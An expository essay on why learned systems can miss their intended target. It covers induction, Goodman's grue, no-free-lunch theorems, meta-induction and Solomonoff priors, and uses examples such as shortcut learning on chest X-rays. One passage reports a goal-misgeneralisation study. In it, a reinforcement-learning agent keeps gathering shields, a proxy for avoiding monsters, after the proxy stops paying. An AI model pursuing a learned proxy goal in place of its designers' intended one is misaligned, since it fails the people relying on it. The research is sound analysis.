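# Machine learning as induction from background theory, and why learned systems may miss their intended target

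## What does it mean for a learning system to miss its target?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which engineers supply examples of a task and a search procedure finds a rule that fits them, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. Spam filters, speech recognisers, chatbots and programs that read medical scans are all made using versions of this process. People then use the rule on cases outside the examples, such as tomorrow's email or a new patient's scan. Almost all of the rule's value comes from these new cases, since people already had the answers for the examples.

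Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Two rules can agree on every case the engineers collected and differ on the next, so a system can pass all its tests and still compute something other than what its makers wanted. This is an instance of what philosophers call the problem of induction, which is that past observations never logically guarantee a claim about unobserved cases. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti classes much of machine learning as the simplest kind of induction, in which many observed cases support a conclusion about the next one. On his account, such induction needs an assumption that the world will continue to resemble its past, plus further assumptions about how it will, because there are indefinitely many ways it could. Here, "background theory" means any assumption about the subject matter that the training data do not supply, even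 one the engineers built in without noticing.

### Examples, losses and rewards

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the system should give for it. Ratti's example is a program that tells French bulldogs from Boston terriers by two measurements, say height and weight. The engineers fix a hypothesis class, the set of functions the algorithm can choose from. Here it might contain every rule of the form "below this height and above this weight, answer bulldog". A loss function assigns a number to each error, and training is a search for the cut-offs that make the total loss on the examples small. A neural network has a far larger class, with one function for every setting of its parameters (its internal numbers, often many millions of them), but training is the same kind of search. Statisticians call the source of the examples the training distribution,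 and generalisation means success on inputs that were not among the examples. Engineers usually estimate it by holding back some examples as a test set. That estimate applies only to new inputs from the same source, so it does not cover distribution shift, where the inputs met in use differ from those seen in training.

Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with a reward. An agent, meaning a program that acts in a game, a simulation or the physical world, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number as its reward. Training adjusts its policy, the function from observations to actions, to increase the total reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained such an agent on a grid where each apple gave a reward of +1 and each collision with a monster gave −1. Shields gave no reward, but each one destroyed the next monster that ran into the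 agent. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so gathering shields indirectly increased the total reward. When the researchers ran the agent for 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone and ended with fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, did almost as well as the one trained on 200-step episodes.

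Shah and colleagues describe both kinds of learning with a family of functions f_θ, one for each setting θ of the parameters, and a score s(f_θ, D_train) for how well a function does on the training data. Learning can go wrong when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, give functions that both score well on D_train but differ on later data. Which function training produces then depends on accidents, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on inductive bias, meaning whatever leads an algorithm to one function over another that fits equally well.

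### The target, the objective and the function

The phrase "what the system was trained to do" can refer to three things. The intended target is what the designers want the system to predict or pursue, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specified objective is the labels, loss or reward that training uses. The learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained system computes.

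Misspecification is a gap between the intended target and the specified objective. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, recounts a case in which researchers looked for the entries in a medical record that best predicted a future stroke. The strongest predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, had the tests and left with a billing code for stroke, rather than who had suffered one, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care. The billing code was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, as clicks do for what readers like and arrests do for crime.

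Misgeneralisation is a gap between the specified objective and the learned function. The function scores well in training, so the gap appears only on new inputs. The shield-gathering agent, for example, was trained with the right reward, and had even collected some apples in training and received points for them. A better reward would not have helped. The stroke model had the opposite problem. Its specified objective was wrong, so training it on another million patients with the same billing codes would not have fixed it.

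### A thousand X-rays from two hospitals

An invented example shows how both gaps can occur in a single dataset. A team wants software that finds lung disease on chest X-rays, and it has 1,000 films. Half come from Hospital A, a referral centre for lung patients. These films all show a lesion (an abnormal patch in the lung), are labelled positive, and have a small mark that the hospital's scanner stamps in the corner. The other 500 come from Hospital B, which screens healthy job applicants. These films show no lesions, are labelled negative, and have no scanner mark.

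The rules "positive if there is a lesion" and "positive if there is a mark" both get all 1,000 labels right. Holding back 200 films as a test set doesn't help distinguish them, because the rules agree on those films too. This is called underdetermination, which means that the data fit several incompatible hypotheses. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise the point by showing that, averaged evenly over all possible target functions, no learning algorithm beats any other on unseen inputs. Hospital C then sends 200 films from ordinary patients, 40 of whom have a lesion. It has the same scanner as Hospital A, so all 200 films carry the mark.

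| Rule for "positive" | Errors on the 1,000 films | Positives at Hospital C | Errors at Hospital C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lesion | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Mark | 0 | 200 | 160 |
| Lesion or mark | 0 | 200 | 160 |
| Lesion and mark | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The films from Hospital C distinguish the rule "lesion" from the rule "mark", but they do not rule out "lesion and mark". Only a film with a lesion and no mark could distinguish "lesion" from "lesion and mark".

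*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in the labels of 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The paper measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive X-ray above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from the third, in Indiana. Another network could identify the source hospital for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, though most other regions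 of the image also indicated the hospital.

They also ran an experiment that resembles the invented case. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the difference in pneumonia rates between the two. When the rates were equal, AUC was 0.739 on films from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on films from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on films from Indiana. So the network used the hospital more when the hospital was more informative. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, which makes its figures imprecise, and 0.641 is still better than guessing. A trained network can compute a blend of "lesion" and "mark" instead of just one of them.

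More recent work suggests that the problem has persisted beyond the networks of 2018. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested them on the other three. One design scored an AUC of 0.941 on the Spanish collection it had trained on and 0.642 on films from Stanford. The losses varied, though. Another design, trained on NIH films, scored 0.913 on those and 0.895 on the Spanish ones.

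### Where the labels came from

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that they came from radiologists' written reports, and that nobody confirmed the disease by biopsy or follow-up. Of the 500 patients with a positive label, 50 have old scars but no disease. Of the 500 with a negative label, 20 have the disease, but it shows on the film only as a faint haze that no report mentioned. The lesion rule still matches all 1,000 labels but is wrong about 70 patients. A function that used the fainter signs to classify every patient correctly would match only 930 labels, so training would rank it below both the lesion rule and the mark rule. More films labeled the same way would only make that ranking more certain.

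Two of the largest public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, get their labels this way. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) describes how an automatic labeller read the summary paragraph of each report and recorded each condition as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report that was labelled as pneumonia even though its summary described nothing to suggest pneumonia. Even if the labeller read every report correctly, its labels would sometimes differ from what experts see in the images. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), expert radiologists reviewed 1,000 chest studies. In 239 the report counted as normal but the image review found an abnormality, and in 194 the report counted as abnormal but the image review found nothing wrong. Zech and colleagues note that doctors diagnose pneumonia from the film together with the patient's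 other signs, so the image alone does not settle the diagnosis either.

The two gaps can also reinforce each other. Mount Sinai's labels counted a film as positive whenever the radiologist had raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used. Zech and colleagues think this may partly explain why its pneumonia rate looked so high. That high rate made detecting the hospital useful for predicting the label.

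Closing either gap requires knowledge that the labelled films do not contain. To correct the labels, someone has to know how reports can differ from the disease, for instance that "cannot exclude" may express caution rather than a finding. Ruling out the mark as a sign of disease requires knowing that lung disease is in the lungs, not in the corner of the film.

The data from Hospital C settled the matter only because somebody picked a suitable hospital. One that again paired marks with sick patients would have left the tie in place. Collecting films from many hospitals at random requires a weaker assumption, that the misleading feature, whatever it is, varies from place to place. That assumption can also fail. Chest tubes treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear on films with that label. Zech and colleagues warn that a network that detects the tubes might do well at hospital after hospital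 and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

### Goodhart's law and how far it stretches

Writers on proxies in machine learning often invoke Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets to guide policy. Each picked the measure of the money supply that had so far tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls being struck that the measures chosen as targets seemed to have broken down worst. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he made the throwaway remark that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist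 Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*.

In both settings, those being measured, whether banks, borrowers or university departments, change what they do once the number matters. Goodhart adds that the authorities have their own reasons to make a target look met. This also happens in machine learning. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a formula to unmanipulated data and publishes it, after which people alter their inputs, at some cost, to raise their predicted outcome.

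Goodhart's law is usually about people reacting to a measure, and X-rays don't react to their labels, so applying the law to the lung software extends its meaning. The extension is justified because training is a form of selection. It searches a great many functions and keeps one for its score on a finite proxy, and a high score is weaker evidence of quality when it is the reason for the choice. The central banks had a similar problem even before anybody reacted to their measures, because choosing the steadiest-looking of several measures favours one whose past steadiness was partly luck. Thomas applies Strathern's sentence to AI for much the same reason, that most current methods work by optimising a metric. Formal treatments such as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) try to make the adage exact.

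Goodhart's law fits the scanner's mark only loosely, because no link collapsed under pressure there. The link between mark and disease was a fact about two hospitals from the start, and it would have misled an intern who wrote down the first rule that came to mind as badly as a network trained for a month. The rule based on the mark and the intended rule both match every label, so searching more or less hard cannot separate them. This kind of underdetermination needs no optimisation pressure. Goodhart's law fits the report-based labels better. The function that is right about every patient matches 93% of those labels, so a search that stopped at any function matching 90% could have ended on it, while a search that requires 100% has to discard it.

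## Why can data alone not settle what a system learns?

More data can eliminate any particular rival to the intended rule, provided someone thinks to collect the right case. In the X-ray example, a film with a lesion and no scanner mark would have eliminated the rule based on the mark. But no finite dataset can eliminate every rival. The arguments for this are much older than machine learning, and they make the modern theorems easier to understand.

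### Hume's problem

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that although bread has always nourished us, it does not follow that the next loaf will. Someone could accept every past observation and still expect the next loaf to be poisonous without contradicting himself. To infer that the next loaf will nourish us, we need a further premise, which Hume took to be that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

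Hume then asked how anyone could justify that premise. Logic can't justify it, because nature could change tomorrow without contradiction. Experience can't justify it either. Nature has been uniform so far, but we can infer that it will be uniform tomorrow only if we already assume that the past is a guide to the future, which is the premise in question. This conclusion is stronger than the familiar point that predictions sometimes fail, because we can suppose without contradiction that induction usually fails.

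### Green and grue

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that assuming patterns continue still doesn't tell us which patterns will. For some future time t, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Every one of them is also grue, because the examination took place before t and the stone was green. So if finding that some emeralds have a property supports the claim that all of them do, the same stones support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". These hypotheses conflict over any emerald that people first examine after t, which is green on one and blue on the other. (No emerald has to change colour for the second to be true.)

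Goodman argued that we cannot reject "grue" merely because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", which also mentions the date. Swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" turns one pair of definitions into the other. Any formal virtue we claim for "green" therefore has a counterpart for "grue", and it looks as though no theory of induction could prefer one to the other.

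Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that this symmetry is the only new thing in the riddle, and that it is self-defeating. In ordinary life, a fact outside the two vocabularies distinguishes green from grue. Gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including colour, and nothing similar holds for grue-like properties. An account of induction can use that fact, so the symmetry no longer constrains it.

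Keeping the symmetry between green and grue would require rewriting all of science in grue-like terms, so that every fact about green had an exact grue counterpart. But then nothing anyone could state would distinguish the two descriptions, and Norton thinks we should treat them as the same facts in different words. He compares this to a night in which every length and duration doubles and every mass halves. If we leave gravity aside, we could not detect the change using any law of physics, and we could describe the same world by saying that someone had halved the units of length and time. So a theory of induction does not fail if it gives no reason to prefer one of two descriptions of the same world.

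I find this convincing as a reply to the claim that no account of induction could favour green. It does not solve the older problem, as Norton accepts, because the fact about gems rests on further inductions in gemology and chemistry. He builds a general view, the material theory of induction, on local facts of this kind. An algorithm given only a list of stones and their colours does not have the fact about gems unless somebody supplies it.

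### Counting the functions that fit

For a finite problem, we can count the rival hypotheses. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a target function assigns one output to each input. A learner has seen the correct output for m of the inputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for this setting, in two parts:

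- Exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with all m observations.
- For any unseen input and any output, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give that output at that input.

A function on n inputs is a list of n outputs, one for each input. The observations fix m entries in the list. The other n−m entries are free, with k choices for each, so k^(n−m) lists fit the data. Requiring a particular output at one unseen input fixes one more entry, which leaves k^(n−m−1) lists. This number is the same whichever output we require, so the functions that fit the data split evenly among the k possible outputs at that input.

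*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example about oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either tasty or not. Someone who has tried six kinds is left with four possible functions from kind to tastiness, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever an algorithm predicts for those two kinds, it is right about both under one function, right about only one under two functions, and wrong about both under the fourth. Every algorithm's error on those two kinds, averaged over the four functions, is therefore one half.

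A held-out test set doesn't change this. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician who randomly draws functions that fit the training data and discards any that fail on held-out inputs. Eventually one passes, but its answers on inputs in neither set are still as random as before. The held-out inputs now count as seen, and the theorem still applies to the rest.

### Nineteen inputs and three observations

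Ebtekar and colleagues work through a case where inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18 and arithmetic wraps around, so that 0 follows 18. The learner observes that the target function outputs 4 for input 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. There are 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) that fit these observations, and for each of the 19 possible outputs at input 0, 19^15 of them (about 15 quintillion) give that output.

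Almost everyone guesses f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. A rival is the cubic

f₂(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11).

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ fits the data perfectly. At 0 the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, and adding 19 × 19 = 361 brings this back into range, giving 9. Because 19 is prime, the product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, so the two functions disagree at all 16 unseen inputs.

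Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when fitting examples leads to good predictions, partly explains why we should prefer f₁. A large hypothesis class contains something that fits almost any data, so a good fit within it is weak evidence. This is the problem of overfitting. There are 19^4 = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less here, and 19 of them pass through the three points. Those 19 give 19 different answers at 0, so restricting ourselves to cubics does not narrow down the value there. There are only 361 straight lines, a₁x + a₀. Two observations are enough to pick out a line, so the fact that f₁ also fits the third is evidence for it.

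Unfortunately, the same argument applies to f₂. It belongs to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361 members. Two observations are enough to pick f₂ out of that class, and f₂ correctly predicts the third. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that this class feels like cheating, since they took its leading terms from a function built around the data. They then ask why it feels tailored when the class of lines does not. Apart from our prior preference for lines, the two cases are formally alike, since each class does well if the function it contains is the truth and badly if the other function is. Learning theory gives us a reason to choose a small class, but no way to know which small class contains something close to the truth.

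Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe rule in general either. Most people would consider a function simple if it outputs 0 for inputs up to 9 and outputs 10 for larger inputs, but this preference does terribly on it.

### Can experience teach us which bias to use?

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the theorem a second time to show that the past success of lines does not by itself justify preferring them. Suppose there are N problems, each with its own target function from n inputs to k outputs, and the learner sees the entire target function for each of the first m problems. There are k^n possible target functions, which can be numbered. The series of problems is then itself a function from positions in the series to those numbers, so the original theorem applies with N in place of n and k^n in place of k. The series that agree with everything seen so far therefore split evenly over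 all k^n possible targets for the next problem.

With 19 inputs and 19 outputs, there are 19^19 possible targets, about two septillion. Suppose the target was a straight line in each of the last thousand problems. The number of possible continuations in which the next target is f₂ still equals the number in which it is f₁.

Appealing to evolution does not solve the problem either. In a toy model from the same paper, an infinite population of creatures contains every kind of hard-wired function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those whose function returns the same number survive. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those inputs correctly. But if the original population contained all functions in equal proportions, only one in 19 of the survivors will survive a new input on the fourth day. Selection on the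 earlier inputs did not make the survivors any more likely to handle a new one.

The result means that a track record bears on the next problem only if we assume something about how that problem resembles the earlier ones. Still, real populations have never contained all functions in equal proportions, and people who choose methods by their track record are usually sensible to do so.

### Hume's argument or Goodman's?

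Machine learning researchers often present the no-free-lunch theorems as a formal version of Hume's argument. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that they instead formalise Goodman's riddle, and he sketches a formal version of the riddle in the same style to show the match. There is a good case for this reading. The theorems assume a single target function that holds for seen and unseen inputs alike, so nature is uniform in that sense. The difficulty is that many functions agree on the inputs seen so far but differ on others. Two such functions, f₁ and f₂, are related roughly as green and grue are.

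Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the theorems as versions of the first half of Hume's argument, because they show that we can suppose a given algorithm does badly without contradiction. They think Goodman raised a different question, which is how to describe what counts as an inductive method. The theorems don't depend on an answer, because they cover every rule from data to predictions, including rules that always predict the opposite of what has happened.

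I don't think it matters much whether we call this Goodman's problem or Hume's. The counting theorem seems closer to Goodman, and its extension to past problems closer to Hume's point about circularity. Norton's reply applies either way. The even split appears only when we treat inputs and outputs as bare labels, and a fact about what they stand for can break it.

### Are all learning algorithms equally good?

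In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved the best-known no-free-lunch theorems, which show that any two learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set when averaged over all target functions. One of his examples is cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms that tests each one on data held back from its training and keeps the one that does best. Unless we assume something about the target, this method has no advantage over anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one that does worst.

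Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept Wolpert's mathematics but object to his averaging over all the functions that fit the data with equal weight. Equal weighting amounts to assuming that every unseen label is a fair coin flip. Nothing can be learned under that assumption, so all algorithms do equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert needs to defend the assumption and hasn't.

They replace it with a weaker claim that needs no averaging. Any algorithm that takes only data performs badly in some situation where another such algorithm performs well. This is because, for any target on which the first algorithm does badly, a second can ignore its data and always output that target. It follows that every such algorithm has an inductive bias, but not that all biases are equally good.

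Their main point is that many standard algorithms take more than data as input. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks whichever function in a hypothesis class makes the fewest errors on the training examples, so the instruction has no meaning until someone supplies a class. With the same three observations, it returns f₁ if the class is the straight lines and f₂ if it is the class built around x³ − 4x², so the choice between them comes from whoever supplied the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this input the model and argue that we should judge the algorithm by how well it does relative to the model.

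By that standard it does well. Suppose the class F is finite, and the training examples are t independent draws from one source. Then the expected error rate of the chosen function on new draws from that source exceeds the error rate of the best function in F by at most

√(ln |F| / 2t),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. This holds whatever the source is like. For a class of a million functions and 1,000 examples, the gap is at most about 8 percentage points, and for 100,000 examples it is under 1 point. Reversing the mathematics shows that an algorithm which picks the function with the *most* training errors closes in on the worst member of the class at the same rate. So there is a clear sense in which minimising errors is better than maximising them. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the set of algorithms it chooses from. In Bayesian learning the model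 is the prior, a distribution of probability over hypotheses before the data arrive, and someone who really holds the beliefs in the prior has to regard the resulting predictions as the best available.

This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because the guarantee is only that we will get close to the best function in the class. For most target functions, even the best function in a small class is a poor approximation.

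### What remains without a justification

The model remains. The bound above is equally true of a class that contains the intended function and a class that contains nothing useful.

The guarantee also depends on the examples and the later cases coming from the same source. In the X-ray example, an algorithm that returned the rule "mark" would have met the guarantee's requirements, and the guarantee would not cover its errors at Hospital C. The hypothesis class contained the intended rule, but the assumption that future films would come from the same source was false.

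Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who think Hume went wrong in looking for one principle behind all induction. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. People can examine local assumptions one at a time. A radiologist can explain why a mark in the corner of a film is not a sign of disease, whereas nobody knows how to check that nature as a whole is uniform. But the radiologist's knowledge came from earlier inductions, which had assumptions of their own, and those came from still earlier inductions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that this regress soon leads beyond machine learning to the ordinary problem of induction, which they do not claim to solve.

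Their defence works best where a person writes down a class and an algorithm searches it. They note that the method is much harder to separate from the model in deep neural networks. A large network can represent such a large set of functions that a bound based on the size of that set may be useless, and part of the bias comes from the training procedure. Ebtekar and colleagues report that, despite much investigation and some results on each side, it is still unclear whether guarantees of this general kind explain how practical networks behave. Nobody has written down the model for these systems, so it is hard to say what we would need to justify.

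### Does meta-induction escape?

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks that induction can be given a stronger justification than one relative to a model. In his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*, he proposes meta-induction. A meta-inductivist tracks how well a pool of prediction methods performs and bases her own predictions on those of the successful methods, rather than studying the world directly.

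The simplest version copies whichever method is currently ahead, and it can be wrong every time even when each method is right half the time. Suppose method A is right on even days, method B is right on odd days, and ties go to A. On day one it copies A and is wrong. B is now ahead, so on day two it copies B and is wrong again, which restores the tie, and the cycle repeats. Schurz instead favours a version that blends the methods' predictions, with weights that depend on past success. In the long run this version does as well as the best method in the pool, whatever the world is like, and the proof assumes nothing about the uniformity of nature. In the short run it may fall slightly behind, by an amount known as its regret.

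Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, argues that this is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because they compare only each algorithm's average performance. They leave room for "free lunches" when we compare two algorithms case by case. For example, A might beat B by a wide margin on a few targets and lose narrowly on many others, so that their averages are equal. Meta-induction has this sort of advantage because it never falls far behind. Wolpert denies that this solves Hume's problem, since under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory such an advantage is no reason to prefer one method to another. He adds that working scientists consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch, so the guarantees are weak when applied to them.

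Schurz and Wolpert also disagree about whether the no free lunch theorems depend on weighting all targets equally. Schurz says that they do, and that this weighting is biased against induction from the start. Wolpert replies that the equal weighting is only a mathematical tool. He says we could use any other prior over targets, and that if we average over all possible priors, the algorithms again perform equally well. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorism*, responds that an even average over all priors makes the same assumption about priors that the theorems make about targets. If every chance between 0 and 1 that the next bit is a 1 counts equally, the average chance is one half, the same as for a fair coin. I think Schurz is right about this. However, Wolpert is right that merely denying the equal weighting doesn't tell us which algorithm to use.

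Schurz also explains why his long-run result doesn't affect Wolpert's averages. The equal weighting gives a total probability of zero to the infinite sequences of events in which meta-induction beats inferior methods. There are uncountably many such sequences, and in his view they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has a chance. His short-run case is more modest. He accepts that, with certain loss functions, every method has the same average regret under equal weighting, but he favors meta-induction because it does well in regular environments and avoids heavy losses in hostile ones.

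Wolpert's most concrete challenge again uses cross-validation and anti-cross-validation. He shows that for some priors, anti-cross-validation beats random guessing while cross-validation does worse than guessing. He takes this to refute any claim that a method such as cross-validation is sure to succeed whenever some method does. Schurz accepts the construction but says it doesn't contradict his theorem, which covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. If anti-cross-validation is one of those methods, her success will converge to its success wherever it is the best of them.

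That reply shows how much the result depends on the pool. If every method in it is bad, the meta-inductivist will be bad too, so the pool plays much the same role as the hypothesis class in empirical risk minimisation. She also needs to find out the right answers as she goes. Suppose her pool consists of the four X-ray rules and she starts work at Hospital C. If doctors confirm each diagnosis, she will soon stop relying on "mark" and "lesion or mark". If nobody tells her the diagnoses, her weights will stay as they were after Hospitals A and B, equal for all four rules.

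## Can a preference for simplicity supply the missing assumptions?

Someone has to choose the pool of methods and the starting weights for Schurz's meta-inductivist. The most ambitious proposal includes every computable method and gives the most weight to those with the shortest programs. It rests on a general reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over all possible targets, nearly all of which have no pattern. The reply is that the world has structure, so a learner that favours simple functions should beat chance on the problems it meets.

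### Measuring simplicity by program length

The Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that makes a given universal computer print x. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a line or two of code prints it. Most strings can't be compressed this much. Fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs.

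In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction. His prior gives a string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the shortest-form programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. This is the chance that the computer's output would begin with x if someone wrote its program by flipping coins. After seeing x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

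*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses a string of ten zeros as an example. One program that fits it prints zeros for ever. Another prints ten zeros and then ones, so it needs a counter and is longer. If the counter takes 20 extra bits, the first program starts with 2^20 times the weight of the second, and the predicted odds that the eleventh bit is zero are about a million to one.

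The method comes with a guarantee, which uses the log loss. For each bit, a predictor loses −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so a coin-flip guess costs one bit and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. Let ξ be the weighted mixture of all the methods, ν any one of them and w its starting weight. On every sequence x, the total losses satisfy

L(ξ, x) − L(ν, x) ≤ log₂(1/w).

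The mixture's probability for x is a sum that includes the term w·ν(x), so it is at least w·ν(x). Taking logarithms proves the result. A method with a 1,000-bit program has a weight of about 2^(−1,000), so the mixture loses at most about 1,000 bits more than that method, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, that averages at most about a thousandth of a bit each. But over the first thousand, the mixture might do no better than guessing while the other method gets everything right.

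No computer can run the mixture. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces this difficulty to an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing the bit it considers less likely. A simple program generates this sequence, yet the predictor never does better than guessing on it. So a predictor that eventually learns every computable pattern cannot itself be computable. Solomonoff's prior avoids this failure only because programs can approximate it but not compute it exactly. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method in the full sense.

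### Simplicity depends on the language

The length of a program also depends on the language. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity answer with the invariance theorem, which shows that for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is because U can run any program written for V using an interpreter whose length doesn't depend on x.

If we fix two computers and let the sequence grow, the constant becomes negligible per bit. But Sterkenburg points out that if we fix the sequence and then choose the computers, the two complexities can differ by any amount. The second case is the relevant one for a real dataset, which is a fixed, finite sequence. Neth describes "gruesome" computers, on which a sequence of zeros followed by ones has a shorter program than a sequence of all zeros. A computer with a built-in instruction for grue would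 likewise make "all emeralds are grue" as short as anyone liked.

Any preference can count as a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues note that, for any prior, some code gives the shortest descriptions to whatever is most probable under that prior. They also cite Leike and Hutter's result that universal priors can distribute their weight in any way over the sequences of a given finite length.

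The usual reply is that the choice of computer stops mattering as data accumulate, because any two Solomonoff priors almost surely converge on the same predictions. Neth grants this but denies that it helps anyone who has to make predictions, because Solomonoff priors are not computable and people must use computable approximations. By Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and then they are not guaranteed ever to agree. More shared evidence may even drive them towards maximal disagreement.

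One could also average over all universal computers instead of choosing one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that this produces the same class of priors as before, so the arbitrary choice is now how to weight the computers. In the study of human concepts, *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) finds the arbitrary choice in how the mind encodes objects before their complexity is measured.

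Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, tries to restrict the languages in which theories can be stated. Any theory can be made short by defining a symbol Ξ so that the whole theory reads "Ξ = 0". Scorzato replies that a theory must also name directly measurable quantities from which everything else measurable can be defined. A single direct measurement gives a value with one connected range of error around it. If someone examines an emerald close to time t, both the wavelength and the time are uncertain. This uncertainty forms one box in terms of green and blue, but it splits into two separate pieces in terms of grue and bleen, because the examiner can't be sure whether the examination came before or after t. Grue therefore can't be measured directly, and a theory stated in terms of grue has to include a definition of it from quantities that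 can, which makes the theory longer.

This breaks the symmetry between green and grue. Like Norton's reply, it relies on a fact from outside the two vocabularies, in this case a fact about instruments. Scorzato aims to describe how scientists choose between theories, not to give a reason to expect the simpler theory to succeed in future. He regards the demand for a guarantee of success as a return to Hume's problem.

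### Simplicity relative to what we already know

Ebtekar and colleagues give up on an absolute measure of simplicity and ask how accessible a method is to someone with particular information. For example, to produce the text of *Hamlet*, someone with no tools needs the full text, while someone with a decompression program needs only a shorter, compressed copy. Someone with an internet connection needs only a one-line command to fetch it, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title. They call everything a predictor can draw on its information vantage point and represent it by a long string q, which might be a snapshot of the World Wide Web. Programs can consult q, and only the instructions for finding things in it add to their length. If a better programming language exists, q contains its interpreter, so the choice of the original computer matters much less.

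Let M^q be Solomonoff's prior for programs with access to q, and let μ_p be a rival predictor that runs on code p, including any data stored in that code. Their theorem is that on any data x

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c.

The term MI^q(p : x) is the number of bits of loss that M^q would save on x if p were added to its background information, and c depends only on the reference computer. A rival can therefore win by a wide margin only if its code already contains information that q lacks about the data. A program that stores next year's football results would win easily, but nobody can write it today. Another theorem shows that no short program can reliably produce such code, even using random numbers.

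The framework also gives an answer to the puzzle of the 19 inputs. We can easily write a learner that settles on f₁(x) = x after the single observation that 4 goes to 4, but we can't write one that picks out the cubic f₂ until we have seen all three observations ourselves, because its code would need to contain information equivalent to them.

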